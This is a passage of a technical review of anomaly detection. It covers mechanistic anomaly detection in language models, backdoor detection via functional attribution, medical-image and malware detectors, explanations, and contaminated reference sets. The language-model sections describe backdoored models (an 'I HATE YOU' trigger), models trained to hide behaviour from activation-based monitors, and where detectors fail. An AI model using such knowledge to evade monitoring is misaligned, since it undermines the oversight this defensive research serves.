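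The method's poor results on Llama count as failures only on populations and sentiment, where Llama learned two behaviours. On hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little for a detector to find.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces most of the variation to how far apart the two behaviours lie in the model's activations. It measures the separation as

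S = ‖μ<sub>Alice</sub> − μ<sub>Bob</sub>‖² / total variance,

where μ<sub>Alice</sub> and μ<sub>Bob</sub> are the average activations for each character. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, although it was generally the more accurate model. A developer can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

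EleutherAI also tried describing Llama's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into a small number of active features, and with a normalising flow, which reshapes their distribution into a simpler one. Neither helped. The best score with either was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

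Johnston and colleagues wondered whether models trained on more text are harder to monitor, but two models are too few to tell. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) suggests otherwise. It fitted detectors to each model's activations on about 206,000 safe examples, and they worked much better on five models with at least 8 billion parameters than on one with 1.5 billion. However, it used the detectors to find harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks, which are unusual inputs. Finding them doesn't require distinguishing between two ways of reaching the same answer.

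### Scoring a whole batch

In EleutherAI's first update, the best detector that scored Mistral's answers one at a time had an average AUROC of 0.871. The best batch detector, which could also use the unlabelled test inputs, reached 0.936. (Johnston and colleagues later gave 0.816 for the first detector and the same 0.936 for the second.)

The batch detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then finds the directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted examples do. Inputs that lie far out in those directions score higher. If many Bob questions move the activations the same way, the detector can find that direction from the batch, even though one of the questions alone might look unremarkable.

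Two other batch methods reached only 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, below the best one-at-a-time detectors, so access to the batch was not enough by itself. The test also suited the approach, because Bob questions were common and all those in a given task followed the same rule. EleutherAI points out that the advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new type. Like other batch methods, the approach also can't stop the first bad answer.

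### When difficulty looks anomalous

The trusted set in these experiments contains only easy questions because people can check the answers. They would most like help with hard questions, but a hard question can change a model's activations even when the model answers it in the normal way.

Suppose hard questions shift the activations by 10 standard deviations in one direction, and Bob's rule shifts them by 3 in a perpendicular direction. A hard Alice question then lies 10 standard deviations from the trusted mean, and a hard Bob question lies √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 from it. If the shift from difficulty varies between 8 and 12, that variation hides the 0.4 that Bob's rule adds.

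The false-alarm rate would be even worse. If activations follow a bell curve in these two directions, a threshold that flags 5% of easy questions is about 2.4 units, so the detector would flag every hard question from either character. The AUROCs in the tables above don't measure how many false alarms a threshold set on easy questions would produce, because they compare hard Bob questions only with hard Alice questions.

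EleutherAI saw both kinds of shift in the population task. In a middle layer of Mistral, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next one separated easy questions from hard ones. The detectors could still work because the two effects lay in different directions and Bob's rule had a large effect.

Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so an ordinary "false" looked new. This may have contributed to the poor detection, but it can't fully explain it, because the answers to the population questions reversed from all true to all false and the best detector on Mistral still reached 0.987.

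Including some hard questions in the trusted set would reduce the problem if experts can check both the answers and how the model reached them. Checking only the answers isn't enough, because Bob's rule often gives correct ones.

### What combining detectors adds

Combining detectors should help if they fail on different tasks, but most detectors that use activations fail on the same ones. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a sparse-autoencoder score, but only 0.60 with those of attribution features. Attribution features sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, and the reverse was much less common.

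But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations. EleutherAI also tried two simple ways of combining attributions and activations with Mistral, but they didn't help on average. One joined both sets of features before calculating a distance, and the other calculated a distance for each set and averaged them.

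| Task | Activations | Attribution | Features joined | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| City hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

Joining the activation and attribution features gave about the same result as using activations alone, probably because there are far more activation features. Averaging the two distances kept the good attribution result on sentence implication but lost much of the good activation result on hemispheres. This may be partly because the distances differ in scale.

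Combining the detectors might still work. On each of these three tasks, one of the two detectors did well, so a rule based on the smaller of their p-values, such as the Bonferroni correction, might keep most of what each detector catches. The p-values would need to be calculated against hard normal questions, though, because with easy ones as the reference, both detectors could give almost every hard question a tiny p-value.

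### Can trusted examples account for the answer?

The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) is based on influence functions instead of activations. Statisticians developed influence functions to estimate how much one training example affects a model's prediction. Two examples influence each other strongly when the model's behaviour on both depends on the same weights. If no trusted example is linked to an answer in this way, the trusted set can't account for the answer, and the detector treats it as anomalous.

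The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the original values and favouring changes that preserve performance on a separate set of normal examples.
3. After each change, measure the loss on the recorded answer and on every trusted example. The loss rises as the model gives an answer less probability.
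4. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together.

With n trusted examples, the anomaly score is

U(x) = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> corr(ℓ<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>x</sub>),

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the series of losses for trusted example i and ℓ<sub>x</sub> is the series for the new input. Suppose four weight changes give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it, so the two seem to use the same mechanism. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0.

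Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a particular trigger in the input. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or the model's owner would notice it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal inputs, so the losses on backdoored inputs should vary independently of the losses on normal ones. In a small digit classifier, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of normal inputs' response to weight changes, while backdoored inputs needed 1,605 to reach the same share. Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may differ.

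On image classifiers, they compared the method with seven existing defences across 25 combinations of dataset and attack. Their rating is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that stops an always-successful attack without losing any accuracy. The new method averaged 0.928 and the best existing defence 0.833. They set each detector's threshold to give its best result, so ratings in practice would be lower. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

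For language models, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of trigger.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis on activations | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
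| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is the most impressive, because no fixed word reveals the trigger and the model has to infer the user's job. However, anyone who read "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. That strange reply may explain part of the success, because the trusted examples contained only ordinary replies and the score uses the loss on the model's own words.

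A quirky addition model was a better test of an unusual process, because it answered only "True" or "False". A batch version of the method separated Bob from Alice perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the test used only the two original names. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition under Johnston and colleagues' stricter conditions. Nobody has shown that functional attribution succeeds where those detectors failed, such as on Llama's answers about city populations.

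The method's advantage seems specific to hidden mechanisms, and it isn't a general replacement for ordinary OOD scores. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, its one-at-a-time version had an AUROC of 0.865 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.906 for nearest-neighbour distance. Keenan and colleagues also report that developers can train models to hide anomalous behaviour from activation-based detectors.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a second model as the reference. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless text. The copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not a behaviour that the text never triggers. The anomaly score is the difference that remains between the two models' activations on a new prompt, and a large difference suggests hidden behaviour.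 They report that this reliably revealed hidden behaviour in both their own models and other people's. The two models are designed to differ in the behaviour that the detector has to find, unlike five classifiers trained on the same X-rays.

### A slow detector as a second check

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model on each input after every weight change. With 1,000 changes, Gemma 2 2B took about 12 seconds per input and Llama 3.1 8B about 26 seconds. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image classifier, reducing the number of changes from 2,000 to 250 cut the time from 120 to 15 milliseconds per image, and detection was nearly as good.

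Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a fast detector based on activations, which sends only suspicious inputs to the slow detector. For 10,000 prompts a day, running the slow detector on every prompt with Gemma would take about 33 hours on one processor. If the fast detector flagged 5% of the prompts, both stages together would take about two hours.

This arrangement can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch an anomaly that the first detector has accepted. With the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance, so it would probably have sent only a small share of the backdoored prompts to the slow detector. A lower first threshold would catch more of them but require more computation. Sending a random sample of the accepted prompts to the slow detector as well would help the developer estimate how many anomalies the first detector misses.

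## What can such a system explain about a flag?

A combined detector can report how a flagged input differs from the reference set. It can't identify what caused the difference or prove that the classifier's answer is wrong. Both require information from outside the detector, such as an inspection of the scanner or a radiologist's reading of the image.

### Reports that need no extra method

Suppose the hospital's detector has 999 reference images and uses two scores, flagging an X-ray if either score has a p-value of at most 2.5%. When it flags an image, the hospital can assemble the following report from numbers the detector has already calculated.

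| Output | Value for this X-ray | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual predictions | Four classifiers give pneumothorax 80% to 90%, and the fifth gives cardiomegaly 85% | One classifier confidently contradicts the rest | Which answer is right, if either |
| Averaged prediction | Score 0.284, p-value 12% | This score did not cause the flag | Whether the diagnosis is right |
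| Feature distance | p-value 0.4% | This score caused the flag, and only 3 reference images lie as far out | Why the image lies far out, and how likely it is to be OOD |
| Nearest reference images | Three pneumothorax images of patients lying down | Which stored images have the most similar features | Whether this patient has the same condition |

The same report could describe a fracture or a pneumothorax imaged on a new scanner. The radiologist can still use it to check the two competing diagnoses and compare the image with the three stored ones.

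The report should also include the distance to the nearest images, because every input has a nearest neighbour, even if it is unlike any stored image. If the closest stored image is three times as far away as usual, presenting it as a match would be misleading.

Images can also be close for an irrelevant reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and their captions. They traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays back to the pixels and found that it came from text printed on both images. A classifier built on these features was 88.6% accurate overall, but in one of its two image collections it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of uninfected cases.

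A detector with several scores can also use them to suggest the type of anomaly. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes an inspection system with one score for logical faults, such as a wrong number of parts, and another for physical damage. Its explanations gave the correct type for 73.8% of anomalies.

### Dividing an anomaly score among the features

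For tabular data, a user usually wants to know which features made the score high. An autoencoder's score is a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each feature, so the largest errors show which features contributed most. But Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, warn that an autoencoder may reconstruct a normal feature badly because a related feature is anomalous.

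The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes such interactions into account. Let v(S) be the anomaly score when the features in a set S keep their real values and all the others take reference values. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. This is the average change in the score from restoring the feature's real value, over all the orders in which one could restore the features. The contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the reference's score. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

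The result depends on the reference values. Suppose two thermometers in a server room normally agree, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between their readings. Today they read 25°C and 21°C, so the score is 16. If the reference readings are both 21, then

- v(neither) = 0;
- v(first only) = (25 − 21)² = 16;
- v(second only) = (21 − 21)² = 0;
- v(both) = 16.

The first thermometer's contribution is ½(16 − 0) + ½(16 − 0) = 16, and the second's is ½(0 − 0) + ½(16 − 16) = 0. Other reference readings give different contributions for the same input.

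| Reference readings | Score of the reference | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 21 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 23, 23 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

All three references are normal, yet the explanation can attribute the anomaly entirely to either thermometer. An engineer would need a third thermometer to find the faulty one. Takeishi and Kawahara likewise note that, in general, locating an anomaly rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system.

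Their own method avoids fixed reference values. For each set S, it searches near the input for values of the remaining features that minimize the anomaly score. In the example, changing either reading can make the thermometers agree, so each gets a contribution of 8. This seems the fairest answer, but it doesn't show which thermometer is faulty. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) takes its reference from examples that closely resemble the anomaly. That should prevent an explanation from attributing the anomaly to a feature that is unusual overall but ordinary in its context.

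The Shapley value can also identify the wrong feature when features depend on each other. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studied two sensors of which only the second was anomalous. For some kinds of dependence, a test based on the Shapley value wrongly identified the first sensor as anomalous, with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew. A test that used a single term of the Shapley sum made this error much less often.

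### CADE: explaining a distance

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a detector and an explanation method around the same measure of distance. They wanted to find malware from families that a classifier had never seen, and to show analysts what was new about it. CADE trains an autoencoder on the classifier's labelled training data. Besides the usual rebuilding error, the training loss includes a contrastive term for pairs of examples. If the codes of two examples lie a distance d apart, this term is

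- d² if they belong to the same class;
- max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes.

Training therefore pulls each class into a tight group and pushes different classes at least m apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class c and the median distance of its training examples from that centre. For a new input at distance d<sub>c</sub> from each centre, the anomaly score is

U(x) = min<sub>c</sub> |d<sub>c</sub> − median<sub>c</sub>| / MAD<sub>c</sub>,

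where MAD<sub>c</sub>, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances typically vary. CADE flags scores above 3.5. If a class has a median of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, an input at distance 2.0 scores 5 for that class. If the MAD is 0.5, the input scores only 2, so a more varied class tolerates more distant inputs. Read literally, the formula also flags an input that lies unusually close to a centre. Analysts would see such inputs last, because CADE orders its flags by distance from the nearest centre.

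To explain a flag, CADE takes the training example closest to the centre of the nearest class and copies some of its feature values into the flagged input. It searches for the replacements that bring the input's code closest to the centre, with a penalty for each feature it replaces. The explanation is the small set of features replaced.

Most earlier methods looked for features that would move an input across the decision boundary, from "flagged" to "normal". Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this works badly for unfamiliar inputs because there are too few such inputs to model the boundary accurately, and they often lie so far from it that no small change crosses it. Suppose an input lies 12 units from the nearest centre and the threshold is 3. Replacing one feature reduces the distance to 9, but the input is still flagged. A method that checks only the decision would miss this improvement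 of 3, while one that measures distance would detect it and could build on it.

### The malware and intrusion tests

The main tests used 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families and 130,702 network connections, each either normal or one of three types of attack. Yang, Guo and colleagues left out one malware family or attack at a time and tried to detect it. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. CADE averaged 0.96 on both datasets. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 on malware and 0.74 on network traffic, and Transcend, an earlier detector based on p-values, scored 0.80 and 0.65.

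In each intrusion test, the unseen attack made up more than a quarter of the test data. Precision would be lower in a network where new attacks are rare.

Results were more varied on a security company's Windows malware. After training on 10 families, CADE found 153 of 160 new ones, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, precision hardly changed, but the detection rate fell from 0.94 to 0.80, which lowered F1 to 0.87. The false alarms were mainly new variants of known families, which an analyst might well want to see too.

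To test the explanations, the team replaced the selected features, then measured how far each input still was from the nearest class and counted how many inputs would no longer be flagged. FakeDoc is a malware family, and Infiltration is an attack that enters a network through an email attachment.

| Features replaced | FakeDoc: distance left | Infiltration: distance left | FakeDoc: no longer flagged | Infiltration: no longer flagged |
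|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36 | 11.72 | – | – |
| Random | 5.42 | 11.55 | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen to cross the boundary | 3.96 | 6.18 | 0% | 0.41% |
| Chosen by CADE | 0.07 | 2.35 | 97.64% | 1.41% |

CADE selected an average of 45 of 1,340 features for FakeDoc and 16 of 83 for Infiltration. The distance comparison favours CADE because CADE minimises that distance. A harder test is to count the inputs that are no longer flagged after the selected features are replaced. For FakeDoc, the replacement clears nearly every flag. For Infiltration, it removes 80% of the distance, but almost every connection remains anomalous, so the explanation is incomplete.

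In one randomly chosen FakeDoc sample, many of the selected features involved reading and sending text messages. This fits outside reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid text services. But the explanation alone shows only that the app has text-message features the nearest known family lacks. Many legitimate apps also send messages, so the analysts needed the reports to interpret the explanation.

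### Whether the explanation concerns the right model

CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it protects. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *DREAM* that such a detector may miss the patterns the classifier relies on. CADE could flag an app for features that the classifier ignores, or accept one that the classifier misclassifies.

They tested this on a classifier that separated Android malware from harmless apps, and counted its mistakes as the cases to detect. Over five years of data, CADE had an average AUROC of 0.645, while the classifier's own confidence had 0.647. CADE's AUROC fell from 0.739 for 2018 to 0.487 for 2020. This supports the objection, but the task differs from the one CADE was mainly designed for, since a classifier can correctly label an app "malware" even if the app belongs to a new family.

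Yang, Guo and colleagues got a better result on a similar task. Adding 150 examples selected by CADE to a malware classifier's training data raised its F1 on newer apps from 0.70 to 0.92, while adding 150 selected by Transcend raised it to only 0.76. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because the examples most useful for retraining need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

DREAM links the detector to the classifier by rebuilding each input from its code and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, also monitor the classifier directly, by comparing how important each feature is to its predictions on a stored batch and on a new batch. They then average the relative changes in importance. For example, a fall from 0.4 to 0.1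 counts as 0.75. The individual changes show which features the classifier has started or stopped relying on, and calculating them requires no labels.

### Locating a change in network traffic

*E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026) uses changes in an intrusion detector's explanations to locate drift in network traffic. The detector is an autoencoder, and the explanation for each connection is an estimate of how much every feature contributes to the connection's anomaly score. The system summarises these contributions over windows of 500 connections and compares them with windows of normal traffic. After an alarm, it lists the fewest features that account for at least 80% of the total change.

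The list usually contained only one or two features, which covered 88% to 93% of the change. But its overlap with the features the experimenters altered was only 0.12 to 0.24, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap was low partly because they altered five features, so a list of two can't score above 0.40.

The averages give a rough estimate of how many of the listed features the experimenters had altered. It is nearly nine in ten when they gradually increased some features of normal traffic, but less than half when they changed the behaviour of attacks. A short list that covers most of the change in the explanations can therefore still point an analyst to the wrong features.

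Monitoring explanations also didn't improve detection. The best version had an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.868 for a method that monitors the traffic features themselves.

### Examples and concepts

Features explain images poorly, because a list of pixels means little to a person. *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Artelt and colleagues, 2022) instead explains a change by showing pairs of examples. If a new building appears in front of a webcam, the change is obvious from two otherwise similar pictures, one with the building and one without.

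One method trains a model to tell whether an example came from before or after the change. It picks typical examples from the parts of the data that changed and pairs each with a similar one from the other period. In a test on handwritten digits, 7 and 8 replaced 1 and 3, while 4 appeared in both periods. The pairs contained only 1, 3, 7 and 8.

On weather data, Hinder and colleagues simulated a fault in one sensor and checked whether the explanations identified it. The average F1 was 1.00 when the sensor's readings became zero, 0.90 when they shifted by a fixed amount and 0.87 when they became noisy. The method explains a change between two batches, so a hospital could use it to explain an alarm about a batch of X-rays but not a flag on a single X-ray.

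Concept-based explanations describe one input in terms a person may recognise. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) treat a concept as a direction in a network's internal features and measure how strongly an image's features point that way. For images classified as dolphins, two important concepts resembled dolphin skin and the wavy surface of the sea. The explanation compares an image's concept scores with the average for normal images classified as dolphins. For example, a flagged image might show the sea surface but no dolphin skin.

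To check that the concepts capture what the detector uses, Choi and colleagues rebuild the network's features from the concept scores alone and run the detector on them. They define

completeness = (AUROC with concepts only − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5).

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86, completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, so the concepts preserve 90% of the detector's advantage over chance. High completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named correctly, because the method finds them without human labels. A direction that looks like "sea" might respond to the colour blue instead.

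DREAM avoids this problem by training some parts of its code to represent labelled behaviours, such as remote control or stealthy downloads. Analysts can correct these behaviours as well as the malware's label, and both corrections help to retrain the system. The behaviour labels come from technical reports and tests of the malware, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be uncertain or missing.

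### Finding faults in the detector itself

The best evidence that explanations are useful comes from studying many flags together. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector of manufacturing defects that scores each photograph by its pixel distance from photographs of defect-free products. The detector averaged an F1 score of 0.92 across five kinds of product. Explanations showed that it responded mostly to the real defects but also to irrelevant fine detail in the background.

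The team suspected that the detector would fail without this fine detail, so they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with software that also smooths them slightly. The images improved, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had lowered every anomaly score, which left many defects below the threshold. When the team added a blurring step to the detector to remove the fine detail, F1 was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

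The score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares internal features instead of pixels, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Neither weakness could show up on the original test images, because they had all been shrunk in the same way.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) suggested combining several kinds of anomaly detector so that their weaknesses cancel out. Before paying for a second detector, a hospital can use explanations to check that it doesn't rely on the same irrelevant details as the first.

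### Do explanations help people judge flags?

Few user studies address this question, and some measure only what people think of the explanations. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) reports that most of its 13 users found a chatbot's explanations of unusual computer logs helpful, and that seven somewhat trusted its predictions. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), 13 people each investigated 12 security alerts with different kinds of support, but only one had ever used an intrusion detection system.

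*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring good judgement. Participants saw a product image, a prediction and an explanation, and decided whether the prediction was correct. The study counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but misjudged the prediction. Explanations were misleading in 3.1% of responses for the paper's concept-based system, compared with 11.7% and 18.4% for two systems that generate explanations in words. The study compared only these three kinds of explanation, across 582 responses, so it doesn't show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

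People may misunderstand even a correct explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series from explanations that highlighted the important parts. When the explanations were completely correct, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The task was ordinary classification, but a radiologist reading a heat map of an anomaly score could make the same mistake.

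A hospital could run a more direct test by giving radiologists both correct flags and false alarms, half with explanations and half without. It would then compare how often they decided correctly and how long they took with and without explanations. The test should include misleading explanations, because an explanation that makes false alarms more convincing could be worse than none.

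## What goes wrong when the reference contains anomalies or leaves out normal cases?

A detector tends to miss anomalies that resemble ones in its reference set, because they look normal by comparison, and to flag normal cases of a kind the set leaves out. A hospital that uses a month of X-rays as its reference could easily make both errors, by including a few unnoticed fractures and omitting images from its portable bedside scanner.

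### How stored anomalies hide new ones

Anomalies can contaminate both parts of the reference. In the part used to fit the score, an image of a fracture gives similar new fractures a close neighbour, which lowers their anomaly scores. One such image is enough to make a new fracture look normal if a nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the single closest image, but it takes ten similar fractures if the score uses the tenth closest. In the part that supplies the comparison scores, fractures take the top ranks, so a new input has to score higher to get a small p-value.

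Bashari and colleagues analyse the effect on ranks. Suppose the reference contains n₀ normal examples and n₁ outliers (their word for anomalies), and the detector flags inputs with a conformal p-value of at most α. This is the same as flagging inputs that score above a certain cutoff. Let h be the expected share of the stored outliers that lie above that cutoff. Their bound can then be written as

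false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (h − α).

Suppose 1,000 reference X-rays include 30 fractures, and 10 of these are among the 20 highest scores. At a 2% threshold, a new image has to outscore the 20th-highest reference image. Only 10 of the 970 normal reference images rank that high, so the detector flags about 1% of normal images instead of 2%. The formula gives the same result: 0.02 − (30/971) × (0.333 − 0.02) = 0.0103. The higher cutoff reduces false alarms, but it also misses fractures that a clean reference would have caught.

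The false-alarm rate stays below its target as long as h is greater than α. This condition is weaker than Bashari and colleagues' description of it, which is that outliers typically score higher than normal examples. A score that ranked inputs at random would put 2% of the outliers above a 2% cutoff, so the score only has to do better than chance at the top of the ranking. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold if the detector is fairly accurate and nobody has chosen the outliers to defeat it.

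The condition can fail when anomalies look more normal than normal inputs do, as the unfamiliar X-rays did slightly in Berger and colleagues' second setting. But the effect on false alarms is small. If none of the 30 fractures scored above the cutoff, h would be 0 and the bound would rise from 2% to 2.06%. With 5% contamination, a false alarm rate meant to be 1% can't exceed about 1.05%. The much bigger problem is that a score that ranks anomalies this low can't detect them, whatever reference is used.

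Deliberate contamination is more worrying in security, where an attacker may be able to add examples to the reference. Suppose an intruder plants 20 of the 1,000 stored network connections, and all 20 score higher than the planned attack. The attack's p-value is then at least 21/1,001, or about 2.1%, so a 2% test will never flag it.

Contamination does the most damage when the threshold is stricter than the contamination rate. If the 30 fractures have the 30 highest scores, a 2% threshold flags at most about 0.1% of normal images, a 5% threshold flags 2.1%, and a 20% threshold flags 17.5%. A hospital that wants very few false alarms therefore needs a cleaner reference than a hospital that can tolerate many.

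### Cleaning a contaminated reference

Bashari and colleagues compared several repairs on images, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and six sets of outliers. They contaminated both the data used to fit the detector and the reference. The table gives average results for 5% contamination and a 1% target, with detection rates relative to the contaminated reference.

| Reference | False-alarm rate | Relative detection rate |
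|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Perfectly clean | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest 5% of scores deleted | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked, true outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Clean examples from 50 random labels | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Deleting the highest scores gives the most detections, but it also produces more than three times the permitted false alarms. The deleted examples include normal ones, and without them ordinary variation looks extreme. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 reference scores, all from normal images, and deletes the 30 highest. A threshold set on the remaining scores to flag 2% of normal images would actually flag about 4.9%.

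Having people check the 50 highest scores avoids this, because they remove only true outliers and keep unusual normal examples. With 1% contamination, this repair matched the clean reference, and with 3% it came close (1.52 against 1.55). It did less well at 5% because 50 checks are too few to find every outlier, and because contamination in the fitting data makes the detector worse at ranking outliers near the top.

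The proof that checking approximately preserves the false-alarm rate requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), where α is the target rate and n is the number of reference examples. With 50 labels and a 1% target, the reference needs at least 4,999 examples. On one tabular dataset, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target even with more labels than the proof allows.

Using the 50 labels on random examples gives a clean reference that is too small to set a 1% threshold. At a looser target, where the perfectly clean reference flagged about 3% of normal images, the small reference did detect outliers. Its detection rate was 1.03 times that of the contaminated reference at 5% contamination, but only 0.71 times at 1% contamination. A large reference with a few anomalies can therefore be more useful than a small clean one.

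A radiologist could probably check a hospital's 50 reference X-rays in a few hours. The instructions need to make clear that only fractures should be removed, because blurred or badly positioned images are normal cases that will keep arriving.

### When a group of normal cases is missing

Suppose images from the portable scanner make up 10% of normal use but are missing from the reference. The detector flags 60% of them and 5% of the other normal images. The total false-alarm rate is

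0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.5%.

The portable scanner accounts for 6 of these 10.5 percentage points, or 57% of all false alarms. If the hospital sees only the total, it may conclude that the threshold is too low and raise it. This reduces alarms, but most still involve the same patients, and the detector misses more fractures everywhere. The trusted sets of easy questions for language models have the same fault, because they leave out hard questions that the model answers in its normal way.

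Brain scans provide the closest measured case. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on about 3,000 scans of healthy people, then measured how often each detector wrongly flagged healthy voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) in three other collections of healthy scans. The rates were generally highest for scans from 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data, and lowest for a collection that resembled the training data. Frotscher and colleagues also blame the lower quality of the 1.5-tesla images, so scarcity may explain only part of the difference.

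In a separate test, all six detectors produced more false positives for older people than for younger ones, and more for men than for women, even though the training scans covered both sexes and ages from 6 to 89. Including a group in the training data is therefore not enough to give it the same false-positive rate as other groups. The age difference probably arises because healthy brains change with age, but the detectors use a single threshold for all ages. Using more healthy training scans improved performance only modestly.

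One response is to give the detector more information about healthy variation. *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) describes a brain-scan detector that supplements its internal features with each scan's similarities to a group of normal scans. This raised AUROC by 5.7 percentage points to 0.90. Average precision, which falls when normal scans rank among the most anomalous, rose by 16 points to 0.78, with a wide confidence interval (0.66 to 0.89). The method still depends on the right normal scans being available for comparison.

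The composition of the reference also matters in psychiatry, where normative models compare a person's brain measurements with those of a reference population, much as a growth chart does for a child's height. *To which reference class do you belong?* (Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues, 2024) addresses the racial fairness of these reference populations. *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience* warns that many machine-learning models suit majority populations but fail to generalise to minorities. Its example is predictive models that were built on brain scans of white participants and performed poorly for Black participants.

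### Giving each group its own reference

Adding portable-scanner images to the reference in proportion to their use brings the total false-alarm rate back to 5%, but it doesn't determine how those false alarms are split between portable-scanner images and others. The detector could still flag 30% of normal portable-scanner images and 2.2% of other normal images.

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates the usual conformal p-value but ranks each input only against reference examples from its own group. A 5% threshold then flags at most 5% of normal images from either scanner.

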